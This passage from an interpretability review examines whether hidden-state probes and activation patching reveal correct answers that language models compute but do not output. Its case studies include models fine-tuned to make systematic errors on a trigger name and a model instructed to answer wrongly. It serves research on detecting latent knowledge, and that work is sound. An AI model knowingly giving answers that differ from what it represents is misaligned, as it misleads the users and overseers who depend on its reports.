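Mixed fitting also rules out more in this game than it would for counts. To recover the truth from the prescribed answer, a probe would have to flip the bit for rivals and keep it for allies, and no weighted sum of answer and role can do that. For a count, a weighted sum of the emitted answer and a signed error flag is enough to recover the truth.

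### Models trained to add wrongly

Researchers can also create disagreements between $Y$ and $M$ by training a model to make errors. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. In the addition task, the first digit of Bob's answers is one too high, such as 801 for 352 + 349. These errors are near misses when measured by digits, and their size and direction never vary.

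They trained probes on prompts with the name "Alice", where the models answered correctly, and tested them on Bob's prompts. The correct answer and the model's output therefore matched in training, as in Jayabahu's ally trials, but here the probes usually predicted the correct answer, especially in middle layers. In later layers they sometimes predicted the model's output instead. This difference is a reason to report results for every layer.

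The advantage of training on Alice's prompts rather than on natural errors is that the probe never sees a wrong answer, so it cannot learn how the model usually errs. For example, if it outputs 7 when Bob's answer starts with 8, it cannot have learned to subtract one from Bob's answers.

The drawback is that these errors arise differently from natural ones. The easiest way to produce an answer with a first digit one too high is to work out the correct digit and then raise it, so we would expect the correct digit to be somewhere in the hidden states. A model that misses a carry may never have computed the correct digit. Success on Bob's sums shows that a probe can find a correct answer that the model has computed and then changed, but it is weak evidence that models compute the correct answer when they make natural errors.

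### Wrong answers unrelated to the correct one

Natural errors are easier to interpret when the wrong answer contains almost no information about the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, a prompt assigns a word such as "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, and asks for the first key's word. Each assignment comes before 256 tokens of filler, which repeats the competing word 12 times. Qwen2.5-3B got 20% of the answers right, and 64% of its errors were other words from a list of about fifty candidates.

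If the model wrongly answers "banana", a probe that reads only this answer can exclude that word but must guess among the other 49, even with a signal that the answer is wrong. The real probe found the correct word in 73.9% of such cases, so it was not correcting a near miss. The test half of the data contained about 200 wrong answers, which gives a standard error of three percentage points.

The probe could still be reading a copy, because the correct word is in the prompt and the model doesn't have to compute it. The copy seems to become readable late, since the probe found the correct word in 8% of errors at layer 18 and in 73.9% at the last layer.

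The prompt also narrows the choice, much as the pair {6, 7} did for 352 + 349. If the hidden state indicates which two words the prompt assigned, and the model picks the wrong one, the other must be correct. A probe could then find the correct word even if the hidden state held no information about which word belongs to which key. In a harder version, the prompt assigns three words in turn to one key, and the model must give the first. The probe found the correct word in 35.4% of errors. Guessing between the two words that the model did not pick would reach 50%, provided that its wrong answer was always one of the three. The probe's accuracy is therefore too low to show that it detected more than which words the prompt assigned.

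A prompt with ten keys and ten different words would be a better test, because eliminating the model's answer would leave nine possibilities. The experimenter should also check how often the correct word has the second-highest output score, because that would explain the late rise in the probe's accuracy just as well as a stored copy would.

### Correct answers that the model rejects

The labels used to train error detectors are also confounded. A model would usually judge a correct answer to be correct, so a detector trained on right and wrong answers may be detecting the model's judgement rather than correctness. Lu (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, using answers that the model misjudged.

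Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models with up to 14 billion parameters and kept the questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly. The questions were about mathematics or came from a dataset about film actors. For each question, Lu chose one correct and one wrong answer and asked the same model whether it believed each answer. Lu counted only clear judgements, where the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The hidden states came from the last token of the answer, before the request for a judgement.

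The informative items are correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. Suppose that correctness shifts the hidden state by $+u$ or $-u$ and self-judgement shifts it by $+v$ or $-v$. The average difference between correct answers that the model endorses and wrong answers that it rejects is $2(u+v)$. On this direction, the average score of wrong endorsed answers minus that of correct rejected ones is

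$$2(u+v)^\top\, 2(v-u) = 4\left(\lVert v\rVert^2 - \lVert u\rVert^2\right).$$

The direction therefore tracks the model's judgement of its own answer if that judgement affects the state more than correctness does, even though both counted equally in choosing the training items.

Lu also built a direction from correctness labels alone, using the difference between the average states of correct and wrong answers. When tested on the other subject, this direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. This held in all four models, whichever subject the direction was built on, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. A correctness probe of this kind would miss exactly those errors that the model endorses.

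Lu then used all four combinations of correctness and self-judgement to estimate one direction for correctness and another for self-judgement. The self-judgement direction predicted the model's judgement on the other subject in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored below chance in those tests, between 0.167 and 0.441, and also in seven of eight tests within one subject.

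These low scores don't show that the states lack information about correctness. Even within one subject, the correctness direction ranks the conflicting answers by $u^\top(u-v)$, which is negative if $v$ points partly the same way as $u$ and is long enough. A probe trained on equal numbers of all four kinds of answer could learn weights that cancel the overlap, as Jayabahu's mixed probes did for truth and prescribed answer. Lu compared average states and did not train such probes. The sample also leaves out answers the model was unsure about, which may be common among near misses.

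The training labels and design can reverse what a probe appears to measure. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) divided failed solutions to math problems by whether the model could still have recovered. They call a failure a "near miss" if new attempts from every point they checked could still succeed, however far off the final answer was. In other failures, a single step made a recoverable solution unrecoverable.

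Researchers trained two probes on the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The probe trained on whether final answers were right scored a ruined solution above a recoverable one 76% of the time. The other, trained on how often new attempts succeeded, did so only 40% of the time. The probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, both rankings could be extracted from the same hidden states, and a researcher with only one of the probes could easily have taken its ranking for the model's own assessment.

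### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Error detectors can also rely on how difficult a question is. Some, for example, could have been distinguishing crowded pictures from sparse ones rather than wrong answers from right ones. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out this explanation.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* makes this comparison for an Ouro model on synthetic logic questions. The probe reads the first 48 tokens of a solution, before the model states an answer. On a first set of questions, its AUROC for predicting whether the final answer would be right was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the model's confidence in those tokens. This gap may overstate the probe's advantage because the baseline contained no information about difficulty.

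On a second set of 1,164 questions, the baseline also included features such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. It scored 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining the baseline and the probe gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the improvement just included zero.

Difficulty did not fully explain the result, though. Among 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same held-out question, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% (confidence interval 64% to 83%), and the baseline did so in 52%.

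Part of this signal seems to be how early the answer appears. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of these pairs but in only 52% of the others. A simple classifier given only the words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens did as well as the probe, picking the right answer in 75% of the 73 held-out pairs. The probe therefore detects something beyond difficulty, but much of it is visible in the text, and none of it has to be a stored answer.

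The result has not carried over to school mathematics. A first test on GSM8K had only 21 wrong held-out answers, below the minimum of 30 set in advance. A second test used 2,000 problems, and the probe picked the right answer in 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with chance. This may be because the model was right about 95% of the time, which left few questions with both right and wrong answers.

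For bare sums, drawing several answers to one prompt cannot produce two different hidden states to compare. Sampling happens after the hidden state is computed, so the state at the equals sign of "352 + 349 =" is the same whether the model goes on to write 6 or 7. An experimenter could swap the order of the numbers or change the worked examples in the prompt, and keep the sums that the model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. The numbers and the correct answer are then the same in both versions, but the model's answer differs. A probe's output should stay the same across the two versions if it reads a stored correct digit, and change if it repeats the digit the model writes.

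### Whether models have privileged knowledge of their own correctness

A model's internal states might contain information about its errors that nobody could get from the question alone. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, ACL 2026) calls this privileged knowledge and reports finding a little of it for factual questions and none for mathematics.

Researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own states at the end of the question, and others used the states of different models given the same question. If the model's own states contain private information about its success, the first probe should be more accurate. Over full test sets, it had no consistent advantage.

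A weakness of this comparison is that a probe on Gemma's states can predict Llama's errors by predicting Gemma's, since the two models were both right or both wrong on 72% to 83% of questions. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. Because the two models' correctness labels are exact opposites there, a retrained probe could have learned to predict one model's success and reverse the prediction.

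On factual questions of this kind, a model's own states gave better predictions than another model's states for all three models on all three datasets, with AUROC higher by 0.015 to 0.034. The advantage appeared in early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from the model's attempt to recall the fact. On two mathematics datasets, the difference ranged from −0.060 to +0.012, so another model's states were about as informative or more so.

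When a probe predicts arithmetic errors, this result favours explanations based on the problem. If Mistral's states predicted Gemma's wrong sums as well as Gemma's own states did, the signal would probably come from the numbers, for example from tens digits that sum to 9. But Ashuach and colleagues studied word problems and competition problems, and they read the states before the models had written any of the solution. A signal found only in a model's own states could still appear while it is working out a sum. Their result also concerns whether an answer will be right, and a model's states could encode the correct digit without any sign that the model is about to write a different one.

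### A test set for sums

The same ideas lead to a much more informative test for the hundreds digit of a sum. The experimenter should first record the size and direction of every error in that digit, since 745 for 645 and 445 for 645 are different kinds of mistake. For errors of one, the useful sums are those whose tens digits sum to 9, sorted by the sum of their hundreds digits. If the hundreds digits sum to 6, the candidates are 6 and 7, which gives four groups:

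| Correct digit | Model writes 6 | Model writes 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | right | one too high |
| 7 | one too low | right |

With equal numbers in each group, the model's digit contains no information about the correct one. A probe that always repeats the model's digit is right half the time, as is one that always switches to the other candidate. A linear probe that reads the model's digit and a flag that marks errors but not their direction can be right on at most three of the four groups, or 75%, because getting all four right would require it to switch in both directions. The same problem arises for a linear probe in Jayabahu's game that reads the prescribed answer and the speaker's role. An MLP probe could combine the two signals and reach 100%, so the test should use linear or logistic probes.

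A linear probe with more than 75% accuracy must have further information about the carry or the direction of the error. It could get the carry by adding copies of the units digits, so the test still needs a baseline given only the inputs. Sums such as 352 + 346 and 352 + 349 are useful because they form a minimal pair with different correct digits. Swapped versions of a sum should all go in the training data or all in the test data.

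Holding out one type of error from training tests whether the probe has learned the model's error patterns. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, did this with errors they had planted in multi-step calculations. The five types included results one too high, results ten times too large and calculations with the wrong operator. They trained a detector on four types and tested it on the fifth, and separately held out whole problems. They conclude that detection does not depend on the surface form of one type of error or on similar problems in the training data.

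Their detectors reached an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model settings, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. Planted errors are also easier to study than a model's own, because the wrong result is already in the text and a detector can compare it with the question.

For a model's own near misses, the most useful thing to hold out of training is one direction of error. Suppose a probe trains on right answers and on answers that are one too high, and is then tested where the model's answer is one below the correct answer $Y$. If the probe has learned to subtract one from the model's answer whenever an error flag is on, it will output $Y-2$. A probe that repeats the model's answer will output $Y-1$, and one that reads a stored correct answer will output $Y$. A probe that uses a single signed error flag will also output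 $Y$ if the flag works equally well in both directions.

Existing data from Qwen 2.5 32B would already allow this. The model miscounted 154 lists, and about 71 of those answers were too low, which is enough to estimate accuracy with a standard error of at most six percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B is unsuitable because almost all of its errors are in the same direction.

Rare errors make such a test expensive. If a share $p$ of answers is wrong and a share $q$ of those errors is of the required kind, then collecting $n$ examples takes about

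$$N = \frac{n}{p\,q}$$

prompts. With 1% of answers wrong, 200 errors of any kind take 20,000 prompts. If only one error in twenty is of the required kind, 200 examples take 400,000 prompts, more than the 320,400 three-digit sums below 1,000.

The four groups are barely feasible for Gemma 2 2B. The hundreds digits can sum to anything from 2 to 8, so 50 sums in every group for each total would require 700 wrong answers. Errors are hardest to collect when the hundreds digits sum to 2, because only 1,000 sums have hundreds digits 1 and 1 and tens digits that sum to 9. If Gemma gets a tenth of these wrong, equally often in each direction, they supply the required 50 errors each way. The experimenter would have to run every sum whose tens digits add up to 9, for a total of 28,000 prompts.

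Errors larger than one are rarer still, making up about 7% of the errors that Wen and colleagues examined on one digit of longer sums. At the same rate, Gemma's 3,329 wrong sums would include about 227, or 113 in each direction if evenly split. That is also too few to train on, but enough for a held-out test with a standard error below five percentage points. Longer sums would supply more, because models make more mistakes on them and there are far more to choose from.

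## Changing hidden states to test whether a value is used

A probe that did well on all four groups of sums would show that the correct digit is decodable, but the model might still not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the output changes as it would if the model used the digit.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching needs two prompts, a base and a source, for which the model gives different answers. The experimenter runs the model on both and saves the hidden states. The experimenter then runs the base prompt again, replaces its state $h_b$ at one layer and position with the source's state $h_s$, and runs the remaining layers. If the answer moves towards the source's answer, something in the state at that layer and position affects the answer.

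Suppose the base prompt is 352 + 346, the source prompt is 352 + 349, and the model writes 6 as the first digit for the base and 7 for the source. Replacing the base's last-layer state at the equals sign with the source's must change the 6 to a 7, because that digit depends only on that state. The same replacement in an early layer may have no effect, because later layers can still use the digits in the base prompt.

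To test one value, the experimenter replaces only the part of the state that seems to hold it. Let the columns of $P$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span this part, or subspace. The new state is

$$h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b),$$

which matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else.

Two controls help interpret the result. The positive control replaces the whole hidden state. If that doesn't change the answer, then failing to change it by replacing a smaller part isn't evidence about whether the model uses that part. The negative control replaces a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as the one being tested, to measure how often an arbitrary change has the same effect. This control is lenient because, when hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, a random 24-dimensional subspace captures on average only 0.6% of the squared difference between two states. *Size-Matched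 Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a stricter control for a vision model, with random changes as large as the real one.

Patching and probing can disagree in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts up to ten shapes without error. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the token that summarises the picture with about 90% accuracy, but replacing that token's state changed the answer only in the final layers. In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the count from the tokens that contain the shapes, yet copying one shape's state from a picture of two shapes into the same place in a picture of one changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probe exceeded 90% accuracy on these tokens, but replacing their states did not change the answer.

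### How near misses mislead an intervention

Suppose a hidden state encodes the correct count along a direction $u$ and the model's answer along a perpendicular direction $v$, and the model outputs the value along $v$. The correct count can then be decoded from the state, but the model doesn't use it. Suppose also that the model answers 8 for a base list of 8 items and 11 for a source list of 12 items, so the two states differ by $4u + 3v$.

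A ridge probe trained only on right answers takes half its output from each direction, as the earlier calculation showed, so it points along $d = (u+v)/\sqrt2$. Replacing the state along $d$ adds

$$dd^\top(4u+3v) = 3.5u + 3.5v.$$

The count along $v$ rises from 8 to 11.5, and the model writes 11 or 12. An experimenter who mistook $d$ for the direction of the correct count would conclude that the model uses the correct count. Errors in the training data reduce this problem. For the probe that takes one eighth of its output from $M$, the count along $v$ would rise by only 0.62.

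Replacing the whole state would have raised the count along $v$ by 3, less than the 3.5 from replacing only part of it, because the rest of the difference, along $(u-v)/\sqrt2$, lowers the count by 0.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts always add up to the effect of the whole. Replacing a part can therefore have a larger effect than replacing the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. This is common with methods that train a direction to change the output. On one benchmark, trained directions scored a median of two to three times as much as the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input instead of rewarding larger effects.

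*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes another way to get a misleading result. A direction may combine two parts: an inactive part, which differs between prompts but never affects the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally stays constant. If two prompts differ by 2 along the inactive part, replacing one prompt's value along an equal mixture of the two parts with the other's adds 1 along the dormant part. The output then changes because of a dormant value that neither prompt would have produced. Replacing the whole state doesn't change the dormant part, which is another reason to run that control.

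With near misses, removing the emitted answer's directions from those of the correct answer before replacing anything fails as a remedy if the directions are found in the usual way. Many experiments average the states for each value of a label and use the differences between the averages. In the worked counting example, lists with correct count $Y$ have an average emitted count of $Y$, so their average state is $Y(u+v)$. Lists with emitted count $M$ have an average correct count of $M$, so their average state is $M(u+v)$. Both labels give the same direction, so removing one from the other leaves nothing to replace.

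Merin found a milder form of this problem in small transformers. In a check before the main experiment, directions fitted to one input also carried part of another, and replacing them changed the other input's value in 40–97% of pairs. Fitting all the values together by least squares avoids this mixing, but for correct and emitted counts it brings back the collinearity problem and makes the variance 29 times as large.

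### A country that the model uses but never writes

Merin's test of whether a value is used starts from such averages, removes the directions of any copied input, and replaces what remains with the corresponding part of a partner prompt's state. The value counts as used if this produces the predicted answer in at least 10 percentage points more pairs than replacing a random subspace does, and the confidence interval for that difference is above zero. It counts as unused if the interval's upper end is below 2 points, and any other result is unclear.

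To test the method on a value that a model computes but never writes, Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model has to work out the country, which the text never names. Merin used 1,038 cities from 25 countries, and the model could place every city correctly.

Replacing the whole hidden state at the last token of the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 85% of pairs. Replacing only the country's directions did so in 79%, and replacing only the directions for the copied city name never did. Swapping in a city from the same country disturbed the answer no more than a random change did. When the country's part of the state came from a prompt about a person's birth country, the answer still changed in 52% of cases. The model therefore seems to represent the country in a form that doesn't depend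 on how the prompt introduced it.

At the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to write the capital, the country was decodable with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 on. Replacing the directions encoding the country there after layers 8, 12 and 16 changed none of the answers. Replacing the whole state after the same layers also changed none, which shows that the state at this position is unused at that stage. By layer 24, replacing the whole state changed every answer, because the model had computed the capital by then. In the middle layers, a probe would have found the country at both positions but would not have shown that only one of them affects the answer.

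This case is easy because a city's name contains little of what identifies its country. Removing the copied name left 99% of the country's directions intact. In arithmetic, inputs and results overlap much more.

### Copied digits in multi-step arithmetic

Kudo and colleagues concluded that models compute sub-answers only while writing a chain of thought. Merin tested this with interventions on the same kind of problem, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2; A = ?", again in Qwen2.5-7B. In a short format, the model writes "B = 5, A = 6" without repeating the equations. If it had already computed B at the end of B's equation, changing the sub-answer there should change what it writes.

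| Part of the state replaced at the end of B's equation | Model writes the partner's sub-answer |
|---|---|
| Whole state | 96% |
| Directions of the copied digit | 96% |
| Directions of the sub-answer, copy included | 30% |
| Directions of the sub-answer, copy removed | 2% |

The 30% is not good evidence for an early sub-answer, because the token at this position is the 2 of "3 + 2". Sub-answers tend to be larger when this digit is larger, so the average states for sub-answers also carry the digit, and replacing them gives the model a different number to add. The remaining 2% is slightly above the random control but too small to count as use under Merin's rule.

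In Kudo and colleagues' own format, the chain of thought repeats the equation for B. With this format, replacing the whole hidden state from layer 12 on, at either the end of B's equation or the last prompt token, did not change the written sub-answer in any of 40 pairs. The model could calculate the sub-answer from the repeated equation, so it might not use one it had worked out earlier. The interventions with a chain of thought therefore don't show whether the model had the sub-answer in advance.

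When the model must answer directly, the final answer is another confound. If $A = 1 + B$, then B and A rise and fall together, so a direction for B also carries information about A. Just before the answer, replacing B's directions gave the partner's answer in 35% of pairs. Removing the copy and the answer from those directions before replacing them reduced this to 3%. However, at the positions tested, this removal left only 35–54% of B's directions, so the test can miss a value that the model uses.

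### Pairs with equal answers and pairs with different answers

Merin got around the final answer by choosing pairs that share it. For example:

- base: A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, so B is 5 and A is 6
- source: A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1, so B is 4 and A is 6

If the base run uses the source's sub-answer and adds its own 1, it will output 5. Neither problem has 5 as its answer, so copying the source's final answer cannot produce it.

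These pairs need no separate directions for B, so Merin could replace whole states. Merin replaced them after every layer at once, at the five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer. If the model carried a sub-answer forward through these tokens, the replacement should have produced the predicted 5. Merin ran 1,000 pairs in which the first digit of B's equation differed and 1,000 in which the second digit differed.

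| Tokens replaced | Equal answers: predicted new answer | Different answers: partner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The digit that differs | 88–90% | 99.8–99.9% |
| Five tokens between B's equation and the token before the answer | 0.2–0.3% | 8.1–8.3% |

The result for equal answers is strong evidence that the model does not carry the sub-answer through these tokens on its own. It does not rule out that the tokens carry the finished final answer, because that answer would be the same in both prompts. Merin therefore repeated the test with pairs that share the first number but have different answers, such as A = 1 + B with B = 3 + 2 or B = 3 + 1. In this test, if the tokens carry either the sub-answer or the final answer, the model should give the partner prompt's answer.

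The 8% is clearly above zero but below Merin's threshold for use. Most of it came from the equals sign near the end, since replacing that token alone gave 5–6%. The token may hold the answer, the sub-answer together with the number to be added, or copies of the inputs, and the experiment cannot show which. The equals sign may also count as the start of the output, in which case the 8% is consistent with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion.

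The model seems to do most of the computation in its late layers. Changing the hidden state at an operand's own token still affected many answers when done after layer 22 of 28, but hardly any when done after layer 23. Merin used only problems with single-digit values that the model answered correctly. The results show how to separate a sub-answer from a copy or a final answer, but not what happens when the model's answer is slightly wrong.

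### Repairing counts by scaling a late layer

Researchers who intervene on a model's wrong answers usually try to correct them. Each transformer layer contains an attention step and then an MLP, whose output is added to the residual stream. Ait Hou and colleagues suspected that late layers turn a correct count into a nearby even number. To test this, they multiplied one late MLP's output by −0.5, which reverses and halves its contribution, and checked whether the model now wrote the correct count.

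They tried this in 16 late layers on every list of 11, 13 or 15 common words that a model had miscounted. To keep lucky successes from inflating the best layer's repair rate, they picked the layer on half of the lists and measured its rate on the other half, over 20 random splits. The rate was 20% for Qwen 2.5 32B, 25% for Qwen 2.5 14B and 5.5% for Gemma 2 27B. Earlier trials on eight lists each had given rates of 75% for Qwen and about 69% for Gemma, so selection had inflated the early results.

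Gemma also favours even numbers, so the same pattern of errors does not imply that the same change will repair them. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the change fixed 84 cases but broke 182.

If the model stores a correct count and a late MLP overrides it, removing the MLP's interference should make the model give the correct count for both odd and even lists. A change that only makes odd numbers more likely would fix the answers for lists of 11 and break those for lists of 12. For the list of 11 where Qwen gave 2 a probability of 0.885 as the second digit, it gave the correct digit, 1, a probability of 0.111. The logit margin is $\ln(0.885/0.111) = 2.1$, so any change that raises the logit of 1 relative to 2 by more than 2.1 would fix the answer, even if the change carries no information about how many words the list contains.

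A finer experiment on Qwen 2.5 32B suggests such a push. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied one late MLP's output by values from 0 to 1.25. As the multiplier rose, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.5% on even lengths and fell from 65.3% to 58.1% on odd lengths, while overall accuracy stayed around 70%. The unmodified model scores about 84% on even lengths and 59% on odd ones. The model could still store a count, since the MLP may also do something useful for even lists. A better test would compare the model's margin between the answers 11 and 12 on lists of both lengths. A uniform push would leave the lists' ranking by this margin unchanged, whereas uncovering a stored count should separate the two lengths better.

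Another intervention moved the hidden state from the average for the emitted count towards the average for the correct count. It corrected at most 33% of the odd-length errors in Qwen 2.5 32B, 43% in Qwen 2.5 14B and 28% in Gemma, but cut Gemma's accuracy on lists it had counted correctly from 100% to 35%. The experimenter supplies the correct count by choosing the target, so success shows that changing the state can change the answer, but doesn't show what the model had stored. When Ait Hou and colleagues instead changed the state just enough for their probe to output the correct count, they found no effect. This is evidence against the output layer using the probe's direction, though the change may also have been too small.

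Venkatesh traced the small Llama model's tendency to answer 8 to a single late MLP. Removing that MLP's output changed the wrong answer, so the MLP causes that error. But for a list of ten words, the number with the highest output score just before that MLP was 12, so the MLP did not overwrite a correct top-scoring answer.

Training part of a model to fix its errors gives even weaker evidence of what its hidden states contained before the training. Garcia retrained only the nine rows of Qwen3-8B's unembedding matrix that score the digits 1 to 9. When the model had to choose among these digits, accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. These rows, of 4,096 weights each, are in effect a multi-class linear probe on the last hidden state, with all the confounds of any other probe. The retrained model got 0% right in free generation. Retraining part of the attention mechanism raised this to 83.1%, but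 that adjusted 7.67 million weights on counting problems and may have taught the model to count better.

### Features that a probe reads and features that drive the output

Even when a probe's direction affects the output, the parts of the state that contribute most to the probe may not be the ones that matter to the model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which had instructions to answer true-or-false statements wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few features out of a dictionary of 16,384:

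$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i, \qquad w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ its direction and $w$ the probe's weights.

They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, $|w^\top d_i|$, and separately by how sensitive the model's True–False margin was to each. The two top-16 lists shared only two features. To test the rankings, they subtracted sets of features from the state and counted how often the answer flipped. Sixteen features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and 54 such features flipped 27%. Equally large sets that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. The features that ranked high only on probe alignment changed the probe's output about five times as much as those that ranked high on both lists.

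Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18% of answers, so the probe was reading something relevant. Removing just 16 features, chosen by their actual contribution to the probe's output, including how strongly they were active, flipped 17.6%. Choosing features by the probe's weights alone failed to identify the important ones.

The flips did not make the model more truthful. Among 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and four from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The imbalance is partly because the model had answered True 710 times and False only 90 times. But the intervention still flipped 12% of the True answers and only 4% of the False ones, so it pushed the model towards False. As with Qwen's even numbers, an intervention can control the answer without making it correct.

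### What a null result needs before it counts

When replacing a value changes nothing, the value may be unused, or the experiment may have failed to detect its use. The whole-state control rules out only some of these failures. An experimenter also has to show that the narrower intervention works on a value of similar strength, at a similar distance from the answer.

Merin measured this in small transformers known to use a hidden value. When removing the copied inputs left 55–67% of the value's directions, the test detected the value in all five models, even with a faint signal. When the removal left 26–44%, the test detected the value in only three of the five models at full strength and in none with a faint signal. The null results from the direct-answer experiment are therefore weak evidence, because the removal left only 35–54% of the directions there. The pairs with equal answers don't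 have this problem because they don't require removing the copied inputs.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a test's sensitivity can vary. It removed directions that ought to matter to a model's output and recorded how often the test detected the removal. The rate was 79% at one layer of a small model and 7% at a layer of a larger one, where removing the direction usually had the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose a value has a 50% chance of being used and the test never gives a false positive. A null result lowers that chance to 17% if the test detects 79% of used values, but only to 48% if it detects 7%.

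Later computation can also undo a change. In the looped Ouro-1.4B, replacing the answer's directions once, at the end of the first loop, changed the written digit to the partner's in 0.9% of pairs. Replacing them at the end of each of the first three loops changed it in 91%. The model was using the answer, but rebuilt it after the single change.

Redundancy causes a similar problem when an experimenter removes a component instead of replacing its contents. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) explains that if several components can each carry a decision, replacing the contents of any one may change the answer even though removing it has no effect. Removal can also set parts of the state to values that no ordinary prompt produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) documents this risk when those parts are set to zero or to their average.

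Measuring only accuracy can also miss the effect of removing a value. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that accuracy cannot fall below a floor. Qwen 2.5 32B counts only 5% of lists of 11 common words correctly, so removing a stored correct count could hardly lower its accuracy on them. On the lists it miscounts, a stored correct count did not determine the answer and might affect only the margins between candidate answers.

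A suitable experiment would pair a list of 11 items with a list of 13, both of which Qwen answers with 12, so that the two lists have the same emitted answer but different correct counts. After the model has written the 1, the experimenter would replace the components along the correct count's directions in the state for the list of 11 with those from the list of 13, then measure the margin of 3 over 1 as the next digit. Replacing the whole state should raise this margin if the margin differs at all between the two lists. If it does, but replacing only the count's components has no effect, and the same method detects equally faint values elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the model does not use the count at that point.
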